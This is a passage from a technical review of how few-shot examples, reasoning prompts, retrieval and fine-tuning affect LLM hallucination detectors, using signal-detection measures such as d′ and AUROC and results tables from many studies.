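| Mistral 7B, questions | 62.5 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 62.0 |

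Falcon3's accuracy of 5.8% is far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain it. The most likely cause is that HaluEval contains both a sound and a hallucinated answer to the same question. The nearest neighbor of a hallucinated answer is therefore often its sound counterpart, and a model that copies that example's label will be wrong.

This explanation doesn't cover every result. Mistral 7B did reasonably well with nearest-neighbor examples, and all the models tested with them had between 40% and 53% accuracy on HaluEval's summaries. But it suggests why similar examples could help FaithJudge and harm these models. FaithJudge's examples show exactly which passage is wrong and where to look in the source. The HaluEval examples have only a "yes" or "no", so a model has to infer which difference between two nearly identical texts matters.

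GA-ICL did best in most of the comparisons, although it uses the same two examples for every case. On two larger models, Phi 14B and Qwen3 32B, it beat the next-best method by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points. Well-chosen fixed examples can therefore work at least as well as examples picked for each new case.

The evidence for GA-ICL has weaknesses, however. Each accuracy comes from a single run, and after Mistral 7B's first result on questions, the researchers adjusted the method for that model and task, which raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 62.0%. They also didn't compare these prompts with a zero-shot prompt, so their results show that the choice of examples matters, but not that any of these choices is better than having no examples.

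### The number and mix of labels

The share of examples in a prompt that contain errors can differ a lot from the share of texts with errors that the model will be given. In FINAL, two of the three solved summaries contain errors, compared with 80% of the summaries in the dataset. In *ToolHACE*, four of the five solved cases contain errors, compared with 55% of the test answers, so a model that inferred the error rate from the examples would overestimate it.

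GPT-5.4-mini's results fit this explanation. Its F1 for recognizing sound answers fell from 76.2 to 63.5, which could happen if it began to flag many of them. Its scores for contradictions, unsupported additions and offers of impossible actions also fell by 6 to 9 points each. Only its score for omitted information rose, from 37.8 to 41.7. The example of this error was apparently the last of the five, and GPT-3 tended to repeat the label nearest the end of its prompt. GPT-5.4-mini may have done the same, but confirming this would require precision and recall for each kind of error. GPT-4o and Kimi didn't show this pattern.

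Simple label copying doesn't explain FINAL's results. Most of the summaries in its solved examples contain errors, which should lead models to flag more summaries, but the last one has none, which should lead them to flag fewer. Each bias could explain the change in two of the models, but not the opposite change in the other two.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to find faulty questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to test language models. The faults include unclear questions and wrong answers marked as correct. They aren't hallucinations, because people compiled the exam, but detecting them is a similar task. Faulty questions are rare, making up about 6.5% of MMLU by the researchers' estimate.

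Their few-shot prompt had two examples of each of five kinds of error. Compared with instructions alone, it raised recall and F1 for all four models. GPT-4o's recall went from 28.9% to 37.4%, and Llama 3 70B's from 10.1% to 17.8%. Examples also raised recall for every model when the prompt asked for chain-of-thought reasoning. But Claude 3 Opus gained only four points of recall in that setting, while its F1 fell from 34.7 to 24.0. The drop suggests that the model produced many more false alarms. When more than nine in ten questions are sound, flagging even slightly more readily can add more false alarms than correct flags.

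The best number of examples also varies, so a fixed rule such as "use five examples" has little support. Bodla and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about ten examples for Qwen3 4B and Falcon3 3B, then leveled off. Allen and colleagues saw little gain beyond two per label, but GPT-5 was still improving at eight on the public mental-health data.

### Long prompts and copied formats

Examples can change the form of a model's answer as well as its judgement. FINAL's solved summaries list each error as a claim from the summary followed by what the source does or doesn't contain. This may lead a model to check each suspected error against the source before listing it, which could be one reason Gemini and Llama raised fewer false alarms.

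In *ToolHACE*, the output format seems to have caused trouble when the prompt included examples. Models had to return a structured record with the kind of error, the exact words of each wrong passage and its position in the answer. The paper reports that they often strayed from this format and repeated the tool call or the tool's output. A program that reads the records may then count a correct judgement as a mistake. The paper also suggests that the longer prompt may have made the task harder.

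One result from Bodla and colleagues looks like an extreme case of the same problem. On HaluEval's summaries, Vicuna 7B's accuracy was 56.3% with GA-ICL's examples, 26.0% with BM25's and 0.0% with examples chosen by perplexity. The model probably didn't give readable answers in the last case, since a model choosing between "yes" and "no" is very unlikely to misjudge every summary. Each example included a full document, so some prompts may have been longer than Vicuna could handle.

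The effect of length is hard to separate from the other effects because every added example makes the prompt longer. Researchers could test for it by replacing the examples with the same amount of text from an unrelated task. If scores fell as much as they did with the examples, length would be the likely cause, and shorter examples might avoid the problem.

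## Do examples make a model more discerning or only quicker to flag?

When examples raise a detector's recall, the detector may have become better at telling hallucinated statements from sound ones, or it may only be flagging more statements. Most studies of few-shot detection don't report enough to tell which. Several results look like a change in how readily the model flags statements. The clearest evidence that examples can also improve judgement comes from a different task, deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

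### Threshold and discrimination

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. It doesn't change how the detector ranks statements by suspicion score, and discrimination depends only on that ranking. If the ranking is random, no threshold will make the detector better at telling hallucinations from correct statements.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, from one so high that the detector flags nothing to one so low that it flags everything. Researchers use the area under this curve, the AUROC, to score probes.

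Many studies report results at only one threshold. Signal-detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, can still estimate discrimination from one recall and one false-alarm rate. It assumes that the scores of hallucinated and sound statements form two bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines the index d′ ("d prime") as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread:

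> d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A detector that flags sound statements at the same rate as hallucinated ones has a d′ of 0, no matter how many it flags.

The invented detector from the first section flagged 10 of 100 statements and caught 8 of the 20 unsupported ones. Suppose that after one solved example it flags 24 statements, 14 of which are unsupported.

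> Without the example: recall = 8/20 = 0.40 and false-alarm rate = 2/80 = 0.025
>
> d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.025) = −0.25 − (−1.96) = 1.71
>
> With the example: recall = 14/20 = 0.70 and false-alarm rate = 10/80 = 0.125
>
> d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.125) = 0.52 − (−1.15) = 1.67

The rise in F1 from 0.53 to 0.64 comes from a lower threshold for flagging, since d′ has hardly changed. A results table that reported only F1 would make this look like a clear success. The last row below shows what better discrimination might look like, with the same recall and no extra false alarms.

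| Detector | Flags | Correct flags | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 2.5% | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| One example, lower threshold | 24 | 14 | 0.70 | 12.5% | 0.64 | 1.67 |
| One example, better ranking | 16 | 14 | 0.70 | 2.5% | 0.78 | 2.48 |

Small differences in d′ mean little here. With only 20 unsupported statements, catching 15 instead of 14 would raise it by 0.15.

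The theory also has a measure of the threshold, called the criterion:

> c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower value means that the detector flags more readily. In the invented case, the example lowers c from 1.11 to 0.31.

Real scores may not fit two equally wide bell curves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions and scored each answer by the probability the model gave it. The scores of right answers varied more than those of wrong answers in all 42 conditions. Hallucinated statements may likewise vary more than sound ones, because they range from blatant to subtle.

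In the invented case, if the scores of sound statements were spread only 0.6 times as widely as those of hallucinated ones, lowering the threshold to the same false-alarm rate would raise recall to only 0.59. The estimated d′ would fall to 1.38 even though the ranking had not changed, and catching 14 errors instead of 12 would be a slight improvement in discrimination after all. A d′ estimated from one threshold is therefore rough, and a full ROC curve is safer.

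### Prompts that move the threshold

The hint in FINAL, which told the models that every summary contained errors, acted much like a lower threshold for flagging errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also dropped the instruction to answer "None" if there were no errors. Average recall rose from 0.57 to 0.58, while average precision fell from about 0.72 to 0.67.

With the hint, Gemini 1.5 Pro listed about 9 more entries for every 100 real errors but caught no more errors. Llama 3.1 405B listed about 12 more entries and caught one more error. The models apparently could not distinguish the errors they still missed from sound material, so almost all the extra entries were false alarms.

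FINAL's few-shot results could also come from changed thresholds. With examples, the models that had flagged few statements flagged more, and those that had flagged many flagged fewer. A cautious model that ranks statements well gains by flagging more, and a model that flags too much gains precision by flagging less. But examples that improved the ranking could produce similar figures. We can't calculate d′ for FINAL because it requires a false-alarm rate. The models listed errors in their own words, so there is no fixed number of sound items they could have flagged from which to calculate that rate.

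We can calculate d′ for the video-question judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested with different mixes of example labels. On NExT-QA, it was 0.78 with one balanced set of examples and 0.84 with mostly "yes" examples. The "yes" examples made the judge far more lenient, but there is no sign that they made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The other balanced set gave a d′ of 0.43, so the content of the examples may have affected discrimination. But with 200 answers, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference could be chance.

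Research on refusals has found a similar pattern. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used d′ and the criterion to study how models respond to safe and unsafe requests. System prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model, mainly changed how readily it refused and had less effect on how well it told safe requests from unsafe ones.

### Better ranking that the threshold leaves unused

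A prompt can also improve a model's ranking without changing many of its verdicts. Hussain and colleagues used a program called MIPRO to rewrite a zero-shot prompt for detecting hallucinations in mental-health chats. Over 50 rounds, MIPRO generated new versions and kept the best.

| Prompt | AUROC | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.629 | 0.283 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Rewritten | 0.757 | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.453 |

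With the rewritten prompt, the model ranked the responses much better but still missed two thirds of the hallucinations. The published figures imply false-alarm rates of only about 3% and 4%, so the threshold was very high with both prompts. At those rates, d′ rises only from about 1.3 to 1.4. The ranking probably improved mostly among responses that scored below the threshold, where it couldn't affect the verdicts. With a lower threshold, the better ranking might have increased recall more.

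This evidence is limited because the dataset contains only 87 hallucinations and Hussain and colleagues give no margin of error for the comparison. They also don't report whether the rewritten prompt contained solved examples, so although the result suggests that a prompt can improve discrimination, it doesn't show whether examples were responsible.

### Why F1 can't settle the question

In the same team's few-shot tests, F1 alone doesn't show how well a model can tell hallucinated responses from accurate ones. If half of the responses in the public dataset were hallucinated, GPT-5's F1 with eight examples could come from a very discerning detector, with a d′ above 2, or from one that is guessing, with a d′ of 0.

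Reporting AUROC as well doesn't help if the detector answers only yes or no. Such a detector provides a single point on the ROC curve, and joining that point to the two corners by straight lines gives an area of:

> (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2

In the invented case, this area rises from 0.69 to 0.79, although d′ hardly changes. An area calculated this way still depends on the threshold.

It can also make comparisons between detectors unfair. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a detector that scores every token on a continuous scale with language models that only marked passages as suspected errors. The detector's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of the best language model on each test. Some of this lead may come from the finer scores, since a model that marks nothing gives every token in the text a score of zero.

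Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for a numerical rating, or by reading the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no". *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (2025) proposes another method for models that give only verdicts. The model compares items two at a time, and many such comparisons produce a ranking. This takes more calls to the model than asking for one verdict per item.

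### A direct test on a different task

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, directly measured how examples affect d′. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUROC of the models' answer probabilities, so the results don't depend on a threshold. The prompts contained 2, 8 or 16 labeled examples, half written by people and half by AI.

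Two examples hardly helped. With 16 examples, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. The table shows the change from no examples to 16 for the models that Laubrock tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

| Texts | Model | Change in d′, base version | Change in d′, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Gemma 3 4B | +0.69 | +0.45 |
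| Chats | OLMo 2 7B | +0.55 | +0.01 |
| Chats | Qwen3 8B | +0.83 | +0.63 |
| Textbooks | Gemma 3 4B | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Textbooks | Qwen3 8B | −0.13 | +0.18 |

Without examples, many of the models had a d′ below zero on the chats, meaning they tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Most of the tuned models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, but in these chats the human messages contained more of them. The examples partly corrected this mistake, but the tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen3 stayed below zero on the chats even with 16 examples.

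Laubrock also tested a prompt that stated what share of the texts came from AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by an average of 1.19, and every shift was toward answering "AI". It changed d′ by an average of only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Telling a model how common AI texts were therefore mainly shifted its threshold, much like the hint in FINAL, while showing it enough examples improved its ranking.

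Hallucination detectors may have a similar fault that examples could correct. The models in FINAL often accepted unsupported details that were true, probably because they treated truth as a sign of support. Lowering the threshold for flagging is a poor remedy, because a true but unsupported detail may look less suspicious than many supported ones. An example that marks such a detail as an error could teach the model to check the source instead. But Laubrock's results come from small models on another task and give little reason to expect much from one or two examples.

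### What examples tell a model

Researchers disagree about what models take from examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that giving examples random labels barely hurt the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer. Matching each text to its correct label seemed to matter much less.

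Jerry Wei and colleagues qualified this in 2023, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They swapped the labels, so that positive reviews, for example, were labeled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large models could follow the swapped ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) ran similar tests on newer small models, including tests of whether one text follows from another, and found that these models could not adopt swapped labels.

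The labels in examples can strongly affect a model's answers even when they teach it no useful rule. Liu gave base models examples of telling cats from dogs, but replaced the labels with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42% to 67% of the probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog" when that was the right answer. They seemed to treat the labels in the examples as the only answers allowed.

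Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tried to measure how much each effect contributes. They tested four models on nine classification datasets with five examples, and divided the gain in accuracy into three parts:

- *Label space*: the model stops giving answers outside the allowed set, such as "neutral" when the choice is between positive and negative.
- *Label format*: the model stops wording its answers in ways that the scoring program can't read.
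- *Discrimination*: the model's readable answers change from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

Label space and format accounted for much of the gain. Discrimination contributed the least, and on every dataset its contribution was negative for at least one model. But ChatGPT showed a clear gain in discrimination on tasks that compared two sentences, which are closest to checking a summary against its source. Examples similar to the new case also improved discrimination significantly, though the models' answers then closely followed the labels of those examples.

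"Discrimination" here means accuracy at a single threshold, which differs from its meaning in signal-detection theory. If half of the statements in the invented case were unsupported, the lower threshold would raise accuracy from 69% to 79%. Long and colleagues would count that as a gain in discrimination, even though the ranking had not improved. Their figures may therefore overstate how much examples improve judgement in some cases and understate it in others.

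A test on newer models separates the two effects more clearly. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) asked models to predict how well reading-test questions separate strong students from weak ones. With four examples, the correlation between GPT-5.5's predictions and the real values rose from 0.129 to 0.263, but among questions for students at the same level, the correlation fell from 0.103 to 0.038. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern. The examples had mainly taught the models the range of the scores and how scores vary with level, not how to rank similar questions.

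*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that correctly labeled examples can lower performance when they contain a different kind of text from the new cases. A detector for chat messages might therefore do worse with examples from news articles.

These studies suggest that examples help less when the instruction already lists the allowed answers and describes the format. Long and colleagues found that such detailed instructions helped about as much as examples. For hallucination detection, examples can then help mainly by showing how strict to be, which may only move the threshold, or by clarifying what counts as an error, which could improve the ranking.

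### How to separate the explanations

An experiment on detection could swap the labels in the examples. Each prompt would contain one hallucinated summary and one sound summary, and the model would score each new summary from 0 to 100. The researchers would compare the ROC curves for correct and swapped labels, using the same summaries throughout. A zero-shot prompt with the same instruction would be the baseline.

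| What the examples convey | Result with correct labels | Result with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| The allowed answers and the format | More readable answers, same ranking | The same as with correct labels |
| How readily to flag | Recall and false alarms rise or fall together, same ranking | Still the same ranking |
| What counts as a hallucination | Better ranking | Worse ranking, perhaps reversed |

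One drawback of swapping labels is that a model may recognize that they contradict the instruction and ignore them, even if it would have learned from correct ones. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a study of models that process sound, used mismatched labels but also blocked the model's access to either the recordings or the labels in the examples, to find out which the answer depended on. Researchers could do the same with the summaries and labels in a detection prompt if they had access to the model's internal workings.

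A milder test would change only the rule that people themselves disagree about, whether a true addition counts as an error. In the Marie Curie example, a strict prompt would label the summary that adds her Nobel Prizes as hallucinated and a plain paraphrase as sound. A lenient prompt would label the Nobel Prize summary as sound and a summary that moved the display from London to Paris as hallucinated. Both prompts would have one example of each label, and neither would contain an obviously wrong label. The instruction would have to leave open whether true additions count as errors.

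The new summaries would include true additions, contradictions and harmless paraphrases. If the examples teach the rule, the strict prompt should produce more flags on true additions and almost the same number on the other two groups. If the examples only lower the threshold for flagging, flags should increase in all three.

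## Which other changes improve detection?

On FINAL, asking a model to reason before listing errors helped more than giving it solved examples. Other methods split the judgement into smaller steps, give the model evidence to check against, or train it on labeled data. Training can raise scores far more than any prompt, but much of the gain may disappear when the texts change.

### Reasoning before the verdict

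Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared several approaches on FINAL's summaries, using the same four models each time. The table gives averages across the models.

| Approach | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Three solved examples | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Splitting the summary into small facts | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
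| Yes-or-no filter, then chain-of-thought | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Perfect filter, then chain-of-thought | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the models found more errors than with examples, at the same precision. A lower threshold for flagging errors would normally have reduced precision, so reasoning probably also improved their judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, as its recall rose from 0.44 to 0.67. GPT-4o, however, found slightly fewer errors than with examples but raised fewer false alarms.

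When a model filtered the summaries by its own yes-or-no verdict, it lost every error in the faulty summaries it wrongly passed. The filter also removed false alarms on sound summaries, but only 20% of FINAL's summaries are sound. Even a perfect filter raised F1 by just 0.03, because it couldn't recover errors the model had failed to list. Filtering might help more in a collection where most texts are sound.

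Reasoning doesn't always help. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, found that asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step lowered its F1 on three of five tasks. They had more success with a fixed sequence of prompts:

1. The model reads a short description of the task and writes a plan for checking the text.
2. It carries out the plan and writes down its reasoning.
3. It reads that reasoning and answers yes or no.

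The table covers two of the tasks, each with 200 HaluEval texts that contain hallucinations and 200 that don't. The counts were calculated from the published F1 and accuracy.

| Task and prompt | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, direct question | 29 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Summaries, task description added | 104 | 43 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Summaries, full sequence | 119 | 42 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
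| Quiz answers, direct question | 41 | 4 | 0.34 | 1.23 |
| Quiz answers, task description added | 53 | 17 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Quiz answers, full sequence | 141 | 75 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The two-sentence task description for summaries more than doubled F1, but d′ barely changed, so the description seems to have lowered the threshold without improving discrimination. Planning and reasoning then helped catch 15 more hallucinations with no extra false alarms, which suggests a small improvement in discrimination.

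F1 doubled on quiz answers, but the model showed no sign of getting better at telling hallucinations from correct answers. The full sequence caught 100 more hallucinations but wrongly flagged 71 more correct answers. Accuracy still rose from 59% to 67% because the original threshold for flagging an answer was much too high. The model had no source to consult in this test, and reasoning can't give it facts it doesn't know.

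The method did much better on questions about medicine and finance, where average accuracy rose from 52% to 83%. So its benefit varies widely even with the same model.

### Models trained to reason at length

Training has led some newer models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, compared such models with ordinary ones on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data in which annotators had marked the passages that the source contradicted or didn't support. Each model had to mark these passages too. Precision is the share of characters marked by the model that the annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of characters marked by the annotators that the model also marked.

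| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary version | 30.2 | 45.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary version | 27.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 42.6 | 47.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

The paired Qwen3 models make the fairest comparison. In both sizes, the reasoning version had higher precision and at least as much recall, so it wasn't just marking more text. But the two versions may differ in other parts of their training. Older reasoning versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters also scored lower, at 27.8 and 33.3, than the newer one with 4 billion.

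GPT-5 missed about 85% of the hallucinations in one set of mental-health chats, but on RAGTruth it found 71% of the hallucinated text. Its problem on RAGTruth was low precision, meaning that it also flagged text the annotators hadn't marked. Some of this may come from the scoring, since a model that highlights a whole sentence loses precision if the annotators marked only one wrong word.

### Splitting a text into claims

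A long summary can contain many statements, and a detector may overlook some of them. Decomposition tries to prevent this by checking one statement at a time. Peisakhovsky and colleagues based their version on FActScore:

1. The model splits the summary into atomic facts, which are small separate claims.
2. It compares each fact with the source and describes any errors.
3. It merges descriptions of the same error.

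One of their examples shows why the last step is necessary. In the source, the police investigated Philips for a month and let it continue operating, but in the summary they ordered Amazon to stop. The atomic facts include "Amazon was investigated" and "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations". Both contain the wrong company, so the model may report that error twice, and the second also gets the police's decision wrong.

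Decomposition reached an average F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that models do better when they can reason freely than when they follow fixed steps. A mistake at any step can also affect the final list. For example, if the first step leaves out a claim, the model never checks it.

Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose F1 was 0.42 with decomposition and 0.57 without. Llama 3.1 405B did slightly better with decomposition. The result gives little reason to avoid decomposition in general, but no reason to expect it to help.

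### Finding evidence

A model that has no source can check only against its parametric knowledge. Retrieval gives it something else to use. A typical system works as follows:

1. It picks out a claim that needs checking.
2. It searches a collection of documents, or the web, for relevant passages.
3. The model compares the claim with those passages.
4. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify.

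Zhao and Zhang tested the value of evidence by adding background knowledge to the quiz questions. With a direct question, this raised the number of hallucinations GPT-3.5 Turbo caught from 41 to 89 out of 200, but its false alarms also rose from 4 to 28. Combining background knowledge with planned reasoning worked much better. Compared with planned reasoning alone, the combination caught only five more hallucinations (146 instead of 141), but it cut false alarms from 75 to 17. F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and d′ from 0.86 to about 2.0.

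This improved discrimination much more clearly than reasoning alone did. But HaluEval comes with a relevant passage for every question, while a real search may find nothing useful or return an inaccurate page.

### Writing down the criteria

Another approach makes the model state what it is judging before it gives a score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, developed a version for checking answers without any source:

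1. The model reads a question and an answer, then chooses a few specific criteria. They come from five broad areas: factual, logical, semantic, temporal and social.
2. It gives each criterion a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
3. It scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion.
4. It multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

> overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

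In the paper's example, the model evaluates the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It weights factual grounding at 60% and temporal consistency and semantic precision at 20% each. It corrects the location to St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gives the answer an overall score of 1.

That score doesn't quite follow from the written analysis. The lowest score on any criterion is 1, so the total can be 1 only if every criterion scored at or near the minimum, yet the model found no temporal problem. The verdict is right, but the criteria may not fully explain how the model reached it.

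On TriviaQA answers, the criteria gave an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.561 for a model that simply evaluated its own answer. The criteria may not account for the whole difference, because the baseline appears to use the Llama model that wrote the answers, while a different model, Qwen2.5 7B, applied the criteria.

Training raised the AUROC much further, to 0.863. Yang and colleagues rewarded the model when its score for an answer was close to the answer's similarity to a reference answer, as measured by a program called BLEURT. But they also used BLEURT to decide which answers counted as hallucinated in the test, so the model was tested on the same measure it had been trained to predict.

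The team also tried another language model, DeepSeek-V3, for both jobs. The trained detector's AUROC was 0.804, barely above the 0.800 of SAPLMA, an older method that reads a model's internal states.

### Letting a classifier decide

A language model can also rate features of a text and leave the final judgment to a simpler program. Hussain and colleagues asked a language model to rate responses in mental-health chats on features such as whether a response seemed to contradict itself, mention an invented entity, use vague wording or sound unprofessional. A classifier then learned from labeled responses how to combine these ratings with the model's own hallucination and omission scores.

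| Method on the new dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own verdict | 1.000 | 0.093 | 0.169 |
| Simple text statistics and a classifier | 0.691 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Language-model features and a classifier | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.717 |
| One probability, basic text statistics and a classifier | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.727 |

Hussain and colleagues think the features help because "Does this response use hedging language?" is a clearer question than "Is this a hallucination?" A simpler explanation may be that much of the improvement comes from training on labeled responses, which also helps to set a suitable threshold. In the last row of the table, Llama 3.3 70B gave only a single probability that the response was hallucinated, and a classifier that combined this probability with statistics such as word count did as well as the detailed features.

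The success of simple text statistics is harder to explain. These included a response's length, punctuation and number of hedging words, and computing them required no language model. They can't show whether a treatment exists or a chatbot has a medical license. The classifier may have learned how hallucinated responses in this dataset tend to be written, so it could fail on a chatbot with a different style.

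The F1 scores are also less impressive than they look, because the test sample was probably split evenly, in which case flagging every response would score 0.667. The text statistics were still somewhat informative, since they classified 67% of responses correctly.

Hallucinations are far rarer in the full dataset, so precision there would be much lower than in the table. The classifier with language-model features caught about two thirds of the hallucinations but also flagged about one in five sound responses. At those rates, it would catch about 59 of the 87 hallucinations in the full dataset and raise almost 900 false alarms.

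### Training a specialist detector

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, so even a small model can become a specialist detector.

The largest improvement came from fine-tuning in *ToolHACE*, the test of answers based on software tools. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters reached an average whole-answer F1 of 95.4, compared with about 65 for much larger models with detailed prompts.

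The specialist had an advantage over the prompted models because it had trained on 37,135 labeled cases and the same procedures had produced both the training and test data. Many of the errors came from a few kinds of deliberate edit, such as changing a value in the tool's output or deleting part of it, and a model can learn to recognize the traces of these edits.

The dataset's creators found two such traces. The final sentence began "Would you like" in 99% of the answers that offered an impossible action. Answers with unsupported additions were longer than sound ones, and answers with omissions were shorter. The creators changed the wording and added sound answers with the same features, but other traces may remain unnoticed.

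Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show how much artificial errors can inflate a trained detector's scores. They compared prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The hallucinations in HaluEval are artificial because its creators told a model to write wrong answers, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ occurred naturally. The table gives F1 scores on question answering.

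| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, instructions only | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Claude, three solved examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| Claude, automatically rewritten prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning a much smaller model nearly solved HaluEval. On natural errors, the fine-tuned model roughly matched Claude with a basic prompt, scoring only 0.05 higher on RAGTruth and 0.03 lower on TRIVIA+. That is an achievement for a model of its size, but the HaluEval result is weak evidence of how well the detector would do in ordinary use.

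The solved examples were cases that Claude had previously judged wrongly. They raised recall on all three datasets and on a small fourth one, but lowered precision on three of the four. F1 changed by at most 0.011. The examples did little except make Claude flag hallucinations slightly more often.

Training brought larger gains when the task was to mark the exact passage. Dong and colleagues started with the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, which had an F1 of 43.6 on RAGTruth. Fine-tuning it on good answers raised that to 58.7. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded each attempt according to how closely the marked passages matched the annotators'. After some poor attempts, a larger model gave hints without revealing the answer.

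This second stage of training raised F1 to 63.3, compared with 51.8 for o3. Precision rose from 57.5 to 67.3 while recall stayed at about 60. The detector became better at marking the right words but hardly any better at deciding whether a response contained a hallucination, where its F1 rose only from 84.7 to 84.8.

Reasoning wasn't essential for good results either. The larger version of LettuceDetect, a small specialist model that labels each token without writing any reasoning, scored 58.9, about the same as the reasoning model after ordinary fine-tuning.

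### The price of labels and computation

A few-shot prompt needs a handful of labeled cases, while training usually needs thousands. Producing good labels is slow and difficult because it requires checking a text against a long source. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds, but individual annotators were still right only about 77% of the time. To get reliable labels, the team collected up to six judgements for each sentence.

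Cheaper labels can weaken a trained detector if more of them are wrong. When Chen and colleagues made about 15% of the training labels wrong, the fine-tuned model's F1 on TRIVIA+ fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.638. The F1 scores for few-shot prompting barely changed and were at least 0.685. A prompt includes only a few labeled examples, so it leaves out most of the wrong labels, and a person can easily check the ones it includes.

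Reasoning requires no labels, but each verdict takes more time and computation. Zhao and Zhang's method uses three prompts instead of one. Yang and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each answer, which took 1.13 seconds instead of 0.23 and raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by only about 0.01.

Models that return only a label and its probability can be much cheaper than general language models. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five of these "decision models" with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. The table shows their results for GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound responses that a model passes.

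| Model | Hallucinated responses missed | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |

Perplexity Decider matched GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy at less than 1% of the cost, but it missed more hallucinations, while GPT-6 Sol raised more false alarms. GPT-6 Sol would suit someone who wants to catch nearly every hallucination, and Perplexity Decider someone who needs to keep false alarms low. Because Perplexity Decider returns a probability, a user could also lower its threshold to catch more hallucinations.

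Liu, Xue and colleagues then passed the first model's least certain cases to a second decision model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, still at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost. But Perplexity Decider trailed GPT-6 Sol by about 4 percentage points at finding contradictions within a text, and by about 8 points at checking whether a response followed instructions.

### When a specialist meets new texts

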